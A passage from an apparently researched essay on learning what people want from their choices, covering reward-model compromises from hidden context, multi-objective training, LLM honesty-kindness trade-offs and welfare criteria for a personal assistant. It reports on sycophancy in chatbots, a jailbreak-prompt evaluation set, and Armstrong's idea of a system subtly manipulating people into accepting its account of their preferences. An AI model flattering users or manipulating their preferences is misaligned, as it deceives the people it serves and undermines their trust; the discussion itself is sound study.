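The maze results are good evidence that one fixed reward for each place can't explain what the mice did, but weaker evidence for any particular set of drives, because a single goal can also produce behaviour with several phases. In the robot recordings, Sheng and colleagues found four intentions, named "approach or depart", "grasp", "carry" and "idle". The first three are mostly steps in moving an object. A person who reaches for a cup, grips it and carries it to the table doesn't have three rival drives, and a switching model that gives each step its own reward repeats the mistake of treating means as ends.

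A model can also identify the phases correctly but get the rewards wrong. In the simulation by Ke and colleagues, a model with place-dependent switching but no memory in its rewards correctly identified when the animal was seeking water and when it was heading home, but failed to recover the rewards. With real data, where the true rewards are unknown, an engineer could easily take sensible-looking phases as confirmation that the rewards are right too.

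Brain measurements offer an independent but so far weak check on the learned rewards. Ke and colleagues also studied mice wandering in an empty arena while researchers recorded their dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The correlations between dopamine and the learned rewards were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27 in the model's five modes. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.3 in data from the same experiment. Most of the variation in dopamine remains unexplained, since a correlation of 0.48 accounts for 23% of it and one of 0.3 for only 9%.

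Changing one drive would be a better test. If researchers let some of the thirsty mice drink before entering the maze and left the port in place, the weight on the water map should fall while both maps keep their shape. If the home map also changes, the program has probably mixed the two drives. Likewise, when the worker's manager stops pressuring her, the weight on one of her learned drives should fall to zero, and the other should be enough to predict what she does on Sundays.

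## Look for compromises inside a trained reward model

The worker's three hours are a compromise between two drives in one person. A chatbot's reward model usually learns from many people, who may have worked under different instructions, so it can contain a compromise that none of them made.

### How many judgements become one score

Developers might ask some judges to pick the more helpful of two replies and others to pick the less harmful one, then train a single reward model on all the comparisons. The model receives the prompt and the reply, but not the judge's name or instructions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information *hidden context*. It can also include the date of a comparison, a judge's lapses of attention or, in the case of the worker and her assistant, the pressure on the worker.

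Suppose a user asks a question whose answer someone could misuse, and the developers have four replies:

- A is a full answer.
- B is a vague answer.
- C is a refusal.
- D is a copy of B with padding.

Half the judges look at helpfulness and rank the replies A, B, D, C. The other half look at harmlessness and rank them C, B, D, A. The table shows how often each reply wins:

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
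| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, full answer | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B, vague answer | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| C, refusal | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| D, padded copy of B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | – | 0.33 |

No single set of scores can fit this table. A ties with both B and D, so all three would need the same score, but B always beats D. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 0.53 for B, 0 for A and C, and −0.53 for D. They predict that B beats A 63% of the time and D 74% of the time, but the true figures are 50% and 100%. A chatbot trained to raise this score would give B, the vague answer, which no judge put first.

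### Why the vague answer wins

An option's *Borda count*, named after a voting rule that ranks candidates this way, is its average share of wins against the other options. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count when hidden context affects the comparisons. (They also count half a win for each option against itself, which doesn't change the order.) The theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give each option any score.

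At the best fit, each reply's predicted number of wins equals its actual number of wins. A reply with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any opponent, so it must also have won more often overall.

B comes first only because the replies include D, which loses to it. Without D, the other three replies would each win half their comparisons and tie. If the developers had padded the full answer instead of the vague one, A would have come first with two thirds of its comparisons won, and if they had padded the refusal, C would have come first. The compromise the reward model records can therefore depend on which replies the developers happened to collect.

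It also depends on how many comparisons they collect under each instruction:

| Share of judges looking at helpfulness | A | B | C | D | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.33 | C, refusal |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.33 | B, vague answer |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.33 | B, vague answer |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | A, full answer |

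The share of judges acts as a trade-off weight, and developers may set it unintentionally when they plan data collection. B ranks first only while the share is between one third and two thirds, so B is a compromise, like the worker's three hours.

In the third row, A beats each of the other replies by 60% to 40%, yet B gets the highest score. This gives judges a reason to misreport. If the helpfulness judges falsely claimed to prefer the padded D to B, B's average would fall to 0.47 and A would come first with 0.60.

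Borda count also doesn't account for how strong people's preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to each of the 20% of users who need it and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

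More comparisons wouldn't help, because populations with different average gains can produce the same comparison results. Suppose half the users gain 3 from a reply and half lose 1, for an average gain of 1. In another population, half gain 1 from the reply and half lose 3, for an average loss of 1. In both populations, the reply beats a neutral one half the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a pair of populations like this to prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone.

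Pooling is less harmful when hidden context acts like random noise. If it shifts each option's value independently, with every shift drawn from the same distribution, the learned ranking usually matches the ranking by average value. The four-reply example doesn't meet this condition, because changing the instruction moves A and C from one end of the ranking to the other and leaves B and D in place.

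### Predict a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each reply. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that reply a beats reply b is

P(a beats b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, a wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, it wins only 64% of the time. The other version gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores.

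A spread of scores can describe the four replies exactly. If first place is worth 3, second 2, third 1 and last 0, then A and C each score 3 half the time and 0 the other half, B always scores 2, and D always scores 1. If you draw a score for each reply in a pair and pick the higher one, splitting ties evenly, you get every number in the table of wins.

To measure how much hidden context matters across a dataset, engineers can calculate

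r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within replies)

An r² near 1 means that the replies explain nearly all the variation in scores. The four replies have mean scores of 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 1. The variance of these means is 0.125, and the average variance within replies is 1.125. So r² is 0.125 / (0.125 + 1.125) = 0.1, and hidden context accounts for the other 90% of the variation.

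Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number. Options from 0.8 up were worth either twice their number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss, so their average value was also their own number. Ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count. By that count, an option at 0.7 wins 80% of its comparisons, while one at 0.9 wins only half even though it is worth more on average. The distributional method correctly gave wide spreads to the options above 0.8.

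They then used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI developer Anthropic in which judges compared some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In the original data, a reward model could guess the instruction from the prompt, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had a language model, GPT-3.5, relabel a random half of the data for the opposite quality. The table shows r² for reward models trained on each kind of label:

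| Training labels | r², mean and standard deviation | r², ten scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The method detected the mixed instructions with no information about them, since r² was lowest for the combined data in both versions. But an r² of 0.53 appears twice in the table, once for mixed labels and once for labels of a single kind, so engineers can't judge a dataset from its r² alone. They need to compare it with the r² of a similar dataset that has a single instruction. The relabelling also made the problem harder to avoid than in the original data.

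The researchers also tested whether the reward models favoured harmful compliance. They used 187 pairs of replies to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, with one safe and one harmful reply in each pair:

| Labels and method | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with helpfulness judges on ordinary prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only, ordinary | 52.4% | 72.6% |
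| Harmlessness only, ordinary | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and standard deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, ten scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions rate each reply by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores, which penalises replies that one group of judges liked and the other disliked. When the distributional models used their mean scores instead, they did worse (30.5% and 32.1%) than the ordinary model, so the improvement came from the caution. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only how the reward models ranked existing replies, and didn't use the reward models to train a chatbot.

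Caution can also make a compromise more attractive. In the four-reply example, the worst score is 0 for A and C but 2 for B, so a cautious chatbot would give the vague answer for almost any mixture of judges.

Someone using this method to look for compromises should therefore check the spreads of the replies that the winner beats. B has no spread, since both groups put it second, but it is recognizable as a compromise because it beats two replies with very wide spreads.

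The method also can't detect a trade-off that every judge makes in the same way. Suppose the developers tell all the judges to balance helpfulness against harm, and they all rank B first. No hidden factor varies between judges, so the spreads are narrow and don't reveal the compromise. A wide spread can also come from one undecided judge, who produces the same comparisons as two judges who disagree. Developers can tell these cases apart by showing some judges the same pair twice.

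### Keep the objectives separate

The most direct remedy is to record what each judgement was about. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this for image generators. Suppose one picture is preferred to another overall because it is prettier, although the other matches the request better. With a single label, training pushes the generator towards both prettier pictures and worse matches. Jang and colleagues instead label each pair with a separate win, loss or tie for each quality, and give the generator these labels as an input during training.

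One paper reports that its method, trained only on pairs where the qualities conflicted, did better than standard training on randomly chosen pairs. Conflicting pairs are therefore worth keeping, although some earlier methods filtered them out.

With separate scores, engineers can test the reward itself for a compromise by changing the weights in the sum of the scores and checking whether the winning reply changes. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, keep one reward per objective and state the weights as percentages at the start of the chatbot's prompt, so a user can change the balance without retraining. If the chatbot gives the vague answer at 50% helpfulness but a full one at 80%, its vagueness was a compromise. The percentages are meaningful only if the scores have comparable scales, because doubling every harmlessness score has the same effect as doubling the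 weight on harmlessness.

Training on a weighted sum of objectives can still make one of them worse, even when it could improve them all. Suppose one small change to a chatbot would improve helpfulness by 3 and worsen harmlessness by 1, and another would improve both by 0.8. If each objective has a weight of one half, the first change is worth 1 and the second 0.8, so training moves towards the first. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, collect separate comparisons for each objective and adjust the weighted update to do more for whichever objective gains least. This adjustment can go too far and favour an objective the user cares little about, so they limit each objective's share of it to the weight the user chose. They report better trade-offs than existing methods on summarisation and safety tasks, with three families of language model.

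Separate labels reveal only the trade-offs that someone thought to name. A judge who rates only helpfulness may still be balancing completeness against length, and the helpfulness score will make that balance look like something she wants for its own sake.

### Count the disagreements before training

Before building separate rewards, developers can check whether two objectives really conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, test two inexpensive measures:

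1. The *conflict rate* is the share of pairs in which the two objectives favour different replies. It requires both labels on the same pair.
2. The *score correlation* shows whether replies that score well on one objective also score well on the other. Tsoi and Dönmez calculate it from replies by a model that hasn't yet had any preference training.

In the four-reply example, the objectives disagree on five of the six pairs, a conflict rate of 83%. With 3 points for first place and 0 for last, the correlation between their scores is −0.8.

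Tsoi and Dönmez calculated both measures for pairs that combined helpfulness with another quality. They then trained chatbots with several different weights on the two objectives and counted a success when both improved. They used scores from people in one dataset, HelpSteer, and scores from the language model GPT-4 in another, UltraFeedback:

| Quality paired with helpfulness | Scores from | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
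| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | People | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| Coherence | People | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| Complexity | People | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| Longer replies | People | −0.16 | 23% | 1 |
| Shorter replies | People | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 18% | None |
| Following instructions | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 19% | None |

The measures predicted the results well with human labels. Correctness and helpfulness improved together, while a chatbot could become more concise only by becoming less helpful. The measures failed with AI labels, where the correlations were high but every trained model scored worse on the second quality than it had before training.

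Much of this apparent conflict seems to have come from length and repetition. Some of the chatbots trained on AI labels wrote about 970 words per reply, and more than 95% of their replies repeated a four-word phrase. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked repetition, these replies became 59% shorter on average and their scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, much closer to what the correlations had predicted. Replies from the chatbots trained on human labels also became 49% shorter, but their scores hardly changed.

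It is unclear whether the replies actually improved or the reward model that scored them just gives repetitive replies lower scores. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and the qualities they measure, Tsoi and Dönmez trained different language models with them, and each result comes from a single training run. The experiment is a good reason to check length and repetition before concluding that two objectives conflict, but it doesn't show that AI labels are always worse for this purpose.

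A low conflict rate doesn't rule out a compromise either. If correctness and helpfulness favor different responses in 30 of every 1,000 comparisons, only those 30 show how much each one counts. A reward model could get them all wrong and still score 97% on held-out data. Developers should test it separately on the conflicting pairs, where a mistaken trade-off would be obvious.

### Change one attribute at a time

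Developers often have a finished reward model but no record of the instructions behind it. They can still check which features of a reply go with high scores. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, built reward models from ten language models and trained them on HH-RLHF. They then added four inputs: the reply's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the reward models scored below 0.74 without these inputs and up to 0.84 with them.

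This suggests that the four features help predict what judges choose, but not that judges want those features. Longer replies may win because they contain more facts, in which case padding a reply wouldn't make anyone like it better. Oprea and Bâra also find that each feature has little effect by itself and that combinations matter more, so a correlation between length and score could miss an effect of length that appears only in refusals.

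Developers can separate these possibilities by changing a single attribute of a reply and comparing the scores of the two versions. B and D in the example are such a pair, because D contains the same information in more words. A reward model that gave D the higher score would be rewarding padding. Changing just one attribute is hard, since cutting words often removes facts, so someone should check that each edited reply still means the same thing.

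To find a compromise, developers also have to vary the incentives behind it. Suppose a reward model prefers a 200-word reply to versions of 50 and 800 words. Judges may have settled on this length because they wanted detail but had little time to read. Developers can write two prompts that ask the same question, one from a user with ten seconds to spare and one from a user preparing a lecture, then check which length the judges and the reward model prefer for each.

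If the judges switch to preferring 50 and 800 words but the reward model still scores 200 highest, the model has learned their compromise as a preference. If the judges also stay at 200, they may like that length for itself. The developers need the judges' choices as well as the model's scores, because unchanged scores are a mistake only if the judges would choose differently.

### How a chatbot weighs honesty against kindness

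Compromises may also show up in a chatbot trained on the reward. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, look for them with a formula that Yoon and colleagues developed in 2020 to explain human politeness. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake and asks a friend how it tasted. The chatbot is given the friend's real opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight remarks, made up of four descriptions and their negations. The formula scores each remark by

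U = w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × presentation

Informativeness is the logarithm of the probability that the baker guesses the right number of stars. Kindness is the number of stars she guesses on average, since a higher guess makes her happier. Presentation is how well the remark makes the friend seem to have a particular mix of frankness and kindness. Murthy and colleagues call this mix φ, where 1 is entirely frank and 0 is entirely kind. The formula turns scores into choices with the same kind of exponential rule that Jeon and colleagues use, and a program finds the weights that best explain the chatbot's answers.

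Some made-up numbers for a one-star cake show how the weights work. They leave out presentation, so the weights on informativeness and kindness add up to 1:

| Remark | Chance she guesses one star | Average guess | Score if informativeness has weight 0.8 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Terrible" | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| "Not amazing" | 0.30 | 2.3 | −0.50 | 0.55 | 1.60 |
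| "Good" | 0.02 | 4.0 | −2.33 | 0.04 | 2.42 |

"Not amazing" ranks first only when the weights are balanced. *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy and Qian, 2025) reports that people in the original study who wanted to be both informative and kind chose indirect remarks like this to describe bad cakes.

Murthy and colleagues fitted the formula to commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that are older than the systems now in use. Versions that reasoned before answering projected a franker mix, with φ about 0.2 higher. When the models were told to make the listener feel good, φ dropped sharply, the weight on presentation rose and the weight on informativeness fell. The researchers had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, which is pleasing a user at the expense of the truth. People given the same goals changed much less than the models,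 with φ at 0.49 when they were trying to be informative and 0.37 when they were trying to be kind.

The study also tracked two smaller models, from the Qwen and Llama families, as they trained on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on informativeness, and training on HH-RLHF led to a higher weight on kindness, so the choice of comparisons affects the balance. But most of the change happened in the first quarter of training, and the two models didn't converge even when trained on the same data.

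The fitted weights usefully summarize how a chatbot answers, but they don't establish that it is balancing two goals. Murthy and colleagues checked the formula on answers they hadn't used for fitting, and its average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights, which are a weak baseline. A chatbot that had simply learned to call every bad cake "not amazing" would also get middling weights, and the formula might predict its answers quite well.

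The instructions to be kind or informative are better evidence, because a fixed habit wouldn't change with them. But they show only that a chatbot can follow an instruction about its goals, not that it was balancing two goals beforehand. A harder test would change the situation without naming a goal. For example, the baker might be entering the same cake in a competition tomorrow, which would make an honest opinion more useful to her. If the chatbot becomes franker, its usual politeness was probably a compromise.

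The formula also covers only a narrow kind of conversation. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) notes that models of this type have mostly explained choices among a few fixed remarks, whereas people writing freely have many other ways of being polite, such as praising the icing or offering a recipe. Murthy and colleagues add that the three goals in the formula come from studies of people and may not best describe a language model.

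The weights also don't show where a compromise came from. The lasting difference between Qwen and Llama suggests that much of a chatbot's balance between honesty and kindness exists before preference training begins. Murthy and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Brian Christian and colleagues that traces biases in reward models to the pretrained language models they are built on. A reward model's preference for vague answers might therefore come from its pretrained model rather than from either group of judges. Developers can check by building reward models from several different language models and training them all on the same comparisons. If only some of them favour vague answers, the comparisons alone can't be the cause.

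## Choose what the system should do with the answer

Suppose the engineers have established that the worker's three hours are a compromise between her standing at work and her time with her family. They still have to decide how many hours her assistant should reserve, and that depends on which part of the compromise they keep:

| What the assistant keeps | Pressure still 6 | Pressure gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
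| The three hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Both drives, weighted as she weights them | 3 hours | 0 hours |
| Both drives, with her standing counted at half | 1.5 hours | 0 hours |
| Her family time only | 0 hours | 0 hours |

### Keep the balance she has

The case for keeping the three hours is that she chose them week after week and may have considered things the engineers left out, such as a colleague who depends on her replies. The policy leaves her almost no worse off while the pressure stays near 6, but once the pressure ends, she is worse off by 9 every Sunday.

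Keeping her trade-off weights avoids that loss, because the assistant applies them to the current pressure. But the engineers then have to know what that pressure is and assume that she would want to keep the same weights.

Any policy that copies behaviour also copies mistakes. Some people prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that such inconsistencies are often unintended mistakes, so a system that reproduced them wouldn't be serving the person's interests. If the worker loses track of time one Sunday and stays at her desk for an extra hour, she wouldn't want the assistant to schedule that extra hour the following Sunday.

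### Look for an option that serves both drives

She has to choose between her standing at work and her family only because of her current options, and the engineers may be able to add a better one. Getting credit for three hours of work without doing it would score 18, compared with 9 for her usual Sunday. The assistant could honestly achieve something close to this by arranging with her manager that Sunday's messages will be answered by nine on Monday. An automatic reply pretending she was at her desk would also protect her standing, but it would deceive her employer.

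In *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, Green and Hojman explain choices as compromises among conflicting preferences that a person holds at the same time. They propose judging the person's welfare by what those preferences agree on. Both of the worker's drives favour a free Sunday with credit over two hours of work. But the drives disagree about whether two hours of work is better than three, so this test can't be used to rank ordinary Sundays.

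Serving both drives can also backfire. Suppose the assistant drafts her replies, so that each hour at her desk earns her three times as much standing. Her score for working x hours on a Sunday becomes 18x − x², which is highest at nine hours.

When no option serves both drives, a system can still avoid doing very badly on either. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) replaces each objective's score s with ln(s + 1) if it is positive and 1 − e^(−s) if it is negative, then adds the results. Large losses on one objective therefore count much more than large gains on another. In a simulated task of carrying bottles that broke if dropped, an agent using this rule learned faster than one using an existing method.

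The rule suits cases where nobody can say how much one value is worth in terms of another. Here the worker's choices show how she trades them off, but the rule doesn't use that information. At a pressure of 6, it would give her about half an hour of Sunday work, which scores 2.75 by her own weights instead of 9. The answer also depends on the units. If the engineers divided both drives' scores by ten, the rule would give her about 1.4 hours, although nothing about her had changed.

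### Serve the drives she endorses

If the worker wishes she didn't care who answers messages, the assistant could give that drive less weight, or none. Stuart Armstrong, who showed with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't identify what someone wants, has proposed a research agenda for building this kind of judgement into a single utility function. It starts with a person's mental models instead of her behaviour:

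1. Collect her *partial preferences*. Each compares situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, and has a weight for how strongly she feels about it. The questions should be short, because a long scenario could create a preference she didn't have before.
2. Group similar partial preferences and extend each group to cover situations she hasn't considered.
3. Put the groups on a common scale, multiply them by their weights and add them. Compromises then emerge from the sum.
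4. Adjust the weights using her *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. A weak meta-preference needn't override a strong ordinary one.
5. Let her views about the method itself, such as a liking for simple principles, affect how the other steps work, and check the result for disasters.

The method also corrects for false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the system should count his wishes for happiness and respect and steer him away from the date.

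An early version of the third step gave half a point to the winner of each comparison and took half a point from the loser. Armstrong found that this could contradict the person's own ranking. Suppose the worker makes five equally strong comparisons. She ranks a picnic above a film and above housework, and she ranks a film above housework, gardening and shopping:

| Activity | Won | Lost | Sum of half points | Corrected score |
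| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picnic | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Film | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Housework | 0 | 2 | −1 | −0.67 |
| Gardening | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Shopping | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |

The picnic and the film tie, although she prefers the picnic. If someone also asks her to choose between the film and ironing, and she picks the film, the film moves into first place. Similarly, the chatbot's vague answer came first because the developers happened to include a reply that it could beat.

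Armstrong's correction sets the scores to minimize the squared error between their gaps and the strengths she stated. The last column shows the result, with the film set at 0. But the correction works only if comparisons link the options. If she compares picnics only with films, and promotions only with pay rises, the engineers can't tell from her answers how many picnics a promotion is worth. They need that exchange rate as the trade-off weight, so some questions have to compare options across the two drives.

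It can also be hard to tell which part of a pull she disowns. Suppose, as before, that the pull of 6 per hour consists of 4 for a better chance of promotion and 2 for relief from her unease about unanswered messages. If she disowns only the unease, her score is 4x − x² and she should work two hours. An assistant that ignored the whole pull would keep her Sundays free of work, but her score would be 4 lower than with two hours of work, because she does want the promotion.

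Much of the agenda is still a plan. Armstrong himself put the chance that it would lead to a safe AI at 10% or a little more.

### Rely on choices that don't conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (working paper 2008, journal article 2009), Bernheim and Rangel avoid deciding which of a person's drives are really hers. The analyst first decides which choices to admit as evidence. One option then counts as better than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available. If her choices conflict, the two options stay unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling an admitted choice.

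Suppose the engineers count both Sundays with a pressure of 6 and Sundays with none, and ignore her occasional slips. She never picks four hours when three are available, so the criterion ranks three hours above four. But when she chooses between three hours and none, she picks three under pressure and none without it. The criterion therefore rules out anything above three hours but doesn't rank the options from zero to three.

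If the engineers don't ignore her slips, the criterion ranks nothing, because under the exponential choice rule she picks every option some of the time. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) also notes that such a strong requirement can leave the ranking incomplete. Bernheim and Rangel are wary of following whichever choice is more common. Frequency depends on how the analyst counts situations, and people may choose best in a rare situation.

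They would instead exclude choices by people who misunderstood their options. One of their examples is American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road and miss traffic coming from the right. Excluding those choices doesn't require anyone to decide what the visitors ought to want.

For the worker, the result depends on whether the pressure counts as part of the option. Bernheim and Rangel treat a condition as part of the option if it affects only what she experiences, and as background if it is a condition of the choice itself. If Sunday work does protect her standing, three hours with the manager watching and three hours without are different options. Her choices then don't conflict, and no work is best once he stops watching. So the engineers have to find out what the pressure does before applying the criterion.

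The criterion also gives no special authority to endorsement. If she locks her account on Saturday to stop herself working on Sunday, Bernheim and Rangel treat the lock as one more choice, even though she seems to have settled the conflict herself. She made that choice a day before the messages arrived, and her choices alone can't show whether people choose better in advance or in the moment. Someone who agrees with Frankfurt that a person's attitude to her own desires matters will find this unsatisfying. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim later wrote that he no longer fully agreed with all his earlier positions, including those in the article with Rangel.

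### Fit the system to its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one thing against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. But over several years a person's preferences change, adapt to her surroundings and conflict from one context to another, so it isn't clear which of them an assistant should satisfy.

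One proposal is that designers should aim for the standards of a good assistant, as negotiated by the people affected. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a user wants, and is cautious about applying a preference from one context to another. It leaves hard choices to the user and helps them choose well. It may also refuse to harm other people on the user's behalf.

By these standards, once the manager changes the policy, the assistant should check with the worker before it continues to reserve three hours, whether those hours were a compromise or what she actually liked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that chatbot developers already do something similar, since a rater who marks a reply as harmless is applying a standard to it rather than reporting what she wants for herself.

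*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) builds on their critique, objecting that current training methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. But *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that standards for a role can be incommensurable too. For example, an assistant may have to weigh respect for the worker's decision to work on Sunday against concern for her health, with no common unit for comparing them.

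Someone also has to decide whose assistant it is. If her employer pays for it, he may think a good assistant keeps his staff reachable, and he will have more power than she does in any negotiation over the standards. The assistant also still has to learn what she wants, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. It can follow the standards perfectly without knowing whether she would miss her three hours.

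### The charge of paternalism

The worker may have a mortgage and good reasons to worry about her job. Engineers who discount that worry are replacing her idea of a good Sunday with their own. They might answer that they are serving her true preferences, the ones she would act on if she reasoned well. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2021) discusses the economist Robert Sugden's objection to this defence. Sugden thinks it relies on imagining a rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts her choices.

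Thoma turns the objection into a dilemma. If the true preferences are supposed to be in people's minds already, it is implausible that everyone who chooses inconsistently has a consistent set. If they are what someone would want under ideal conditions, they may not be that person's own. A woman might have no wish to read if she already knew everything, but that doesn't show what she wants to read now. Thoma thinks the defence can work only if the ideal reasoning starts from what the person already cares about, and argues that Bernheim and Rangel's criterion survives the objection when understood this way.

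Sugden himself proposes counting a change as an improvement if it adds to people's options. This avoids judging their desires, but gives a strange result for a worker who is tempted to overwork. It counts adding a six-hour option to a three-hour one as an improvement, even though this made her 18 worse off in Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

The best reply to the charge of paternalism is that keeping the observed balance isn't neutral either. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that choices reflect institutions, adaptation and power as well as welfare, and that AI systems can shape the preferences they observe. If the assistant keeps the worker at her desk every Sunday, her colleagues will come to expect replies, and that may replace the pressure the new manager removed.

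This reply shows that no option is neutral, but not that the engineers know better than she does. How far the charge applies depends on what they change. If the manager has lifted the pressure, an assistant that clears her Sundays is following her own weights. If the pressure is still 6 and the assistant clears them because its designers disapprove of weekend work, it overrules her and leaves her 9 worse off by her own score. Reducing a weight at her request is much easier to defend, especially if she can reverse the change.

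Armstrong considers a more intrusive option, in which the system subtly manipulates people towards accepting its account of what they really want. He expects people to reject such an account otherwise, partly because a machine produced it, and suggests that designers might want the manipulation if they are confident the account is safe. A commenter replied that people who found out would trust the system less. They would have good reason to, because a system that can change someone's answers can make almost any account of their preferences come true.

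### Limit the loss while the answer is uncertain

Suppose the pressure has gone, but the engineers don't know whether it had doubled or tripled in their earlier data. The worker therefore wants either no Sunday work or 1.5 hours. If the assistant reserves x hours, she loses x² in one case and (x − 1.5)² in the other:

| Hours reserved | Loss if she wants 0 | Loss if she wants 1.5 | Larger loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
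| 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.25 | 9 |

Reserving 0.75 hours limits her loss to about 0.56, whether she wants no work or 1.5 hours of it. Reserving the learned three hours gives her a far larger loss than any other option in the table if she wants no work, and does no better than reserving none if she wants 1.5 hours.

This method, called *minimax regret*, chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies it to agents whose reward is only partly known, and prefers it to *maximin*, which chooses the option with the best worst-case score. The worker's possible scores are −x² and 3x − x², so maximin would reserve no hours and risk a regret of 2.25. Maximin also depends on constants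 that her choices don't reveal. Adding 5 to the first score would change maximin's answer to 1.5 hours but wouldn't affect regret.

The hedge has three weaknesses:

- **It ignores probabilities.** If the engineers are 90% sure that she wants no work, reserving 0.15 hours gives an average loss of 0.20, compared with 0.56 for the hedge.
- **It depends on the list of explanations.** If they add the possibility that she simply likes three hours, the hedge moves to 1.5 hours and the largest loss rises to 2.25, however unlikely that explanation is.
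- **A middle course may be the worst one.** Suppose that doing any work at all costs her an extra 2, because the family has to cancel its day out. Reserving no hours now costs her at most 0.25, while reserving 0.75 could cost her 2.56.

### When a question is worth more than the hedge

The hedge loses 0.56 every Sunday, or about 29 over a year. If one question would settle the matter, it is worth asking even for the sake of a single Sunday, as long as she loses less than 0.56 from the interruption. Even if she lost 5 from a long interview, the better choices would make up that loss after nine Sundays.

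Her answer may be wrong, though. The table shows the average loss per Sunday if the engineers start with even odds. In the last column, the assistant allows for possible error by reserving 1.5 hours multiplied by the probability that she wants them:

| Chance her answer is right | Follow the answer exactly | Allow for error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
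| 60% | 0.90 | 0.54 |

If her answer is right less than 75% of the time, an assistant that follows it exactly does worse than one that never asks. If the assistant allows for the chance that she is wrong, even a doubtful answer helps a little, provided asking has almost no downside.

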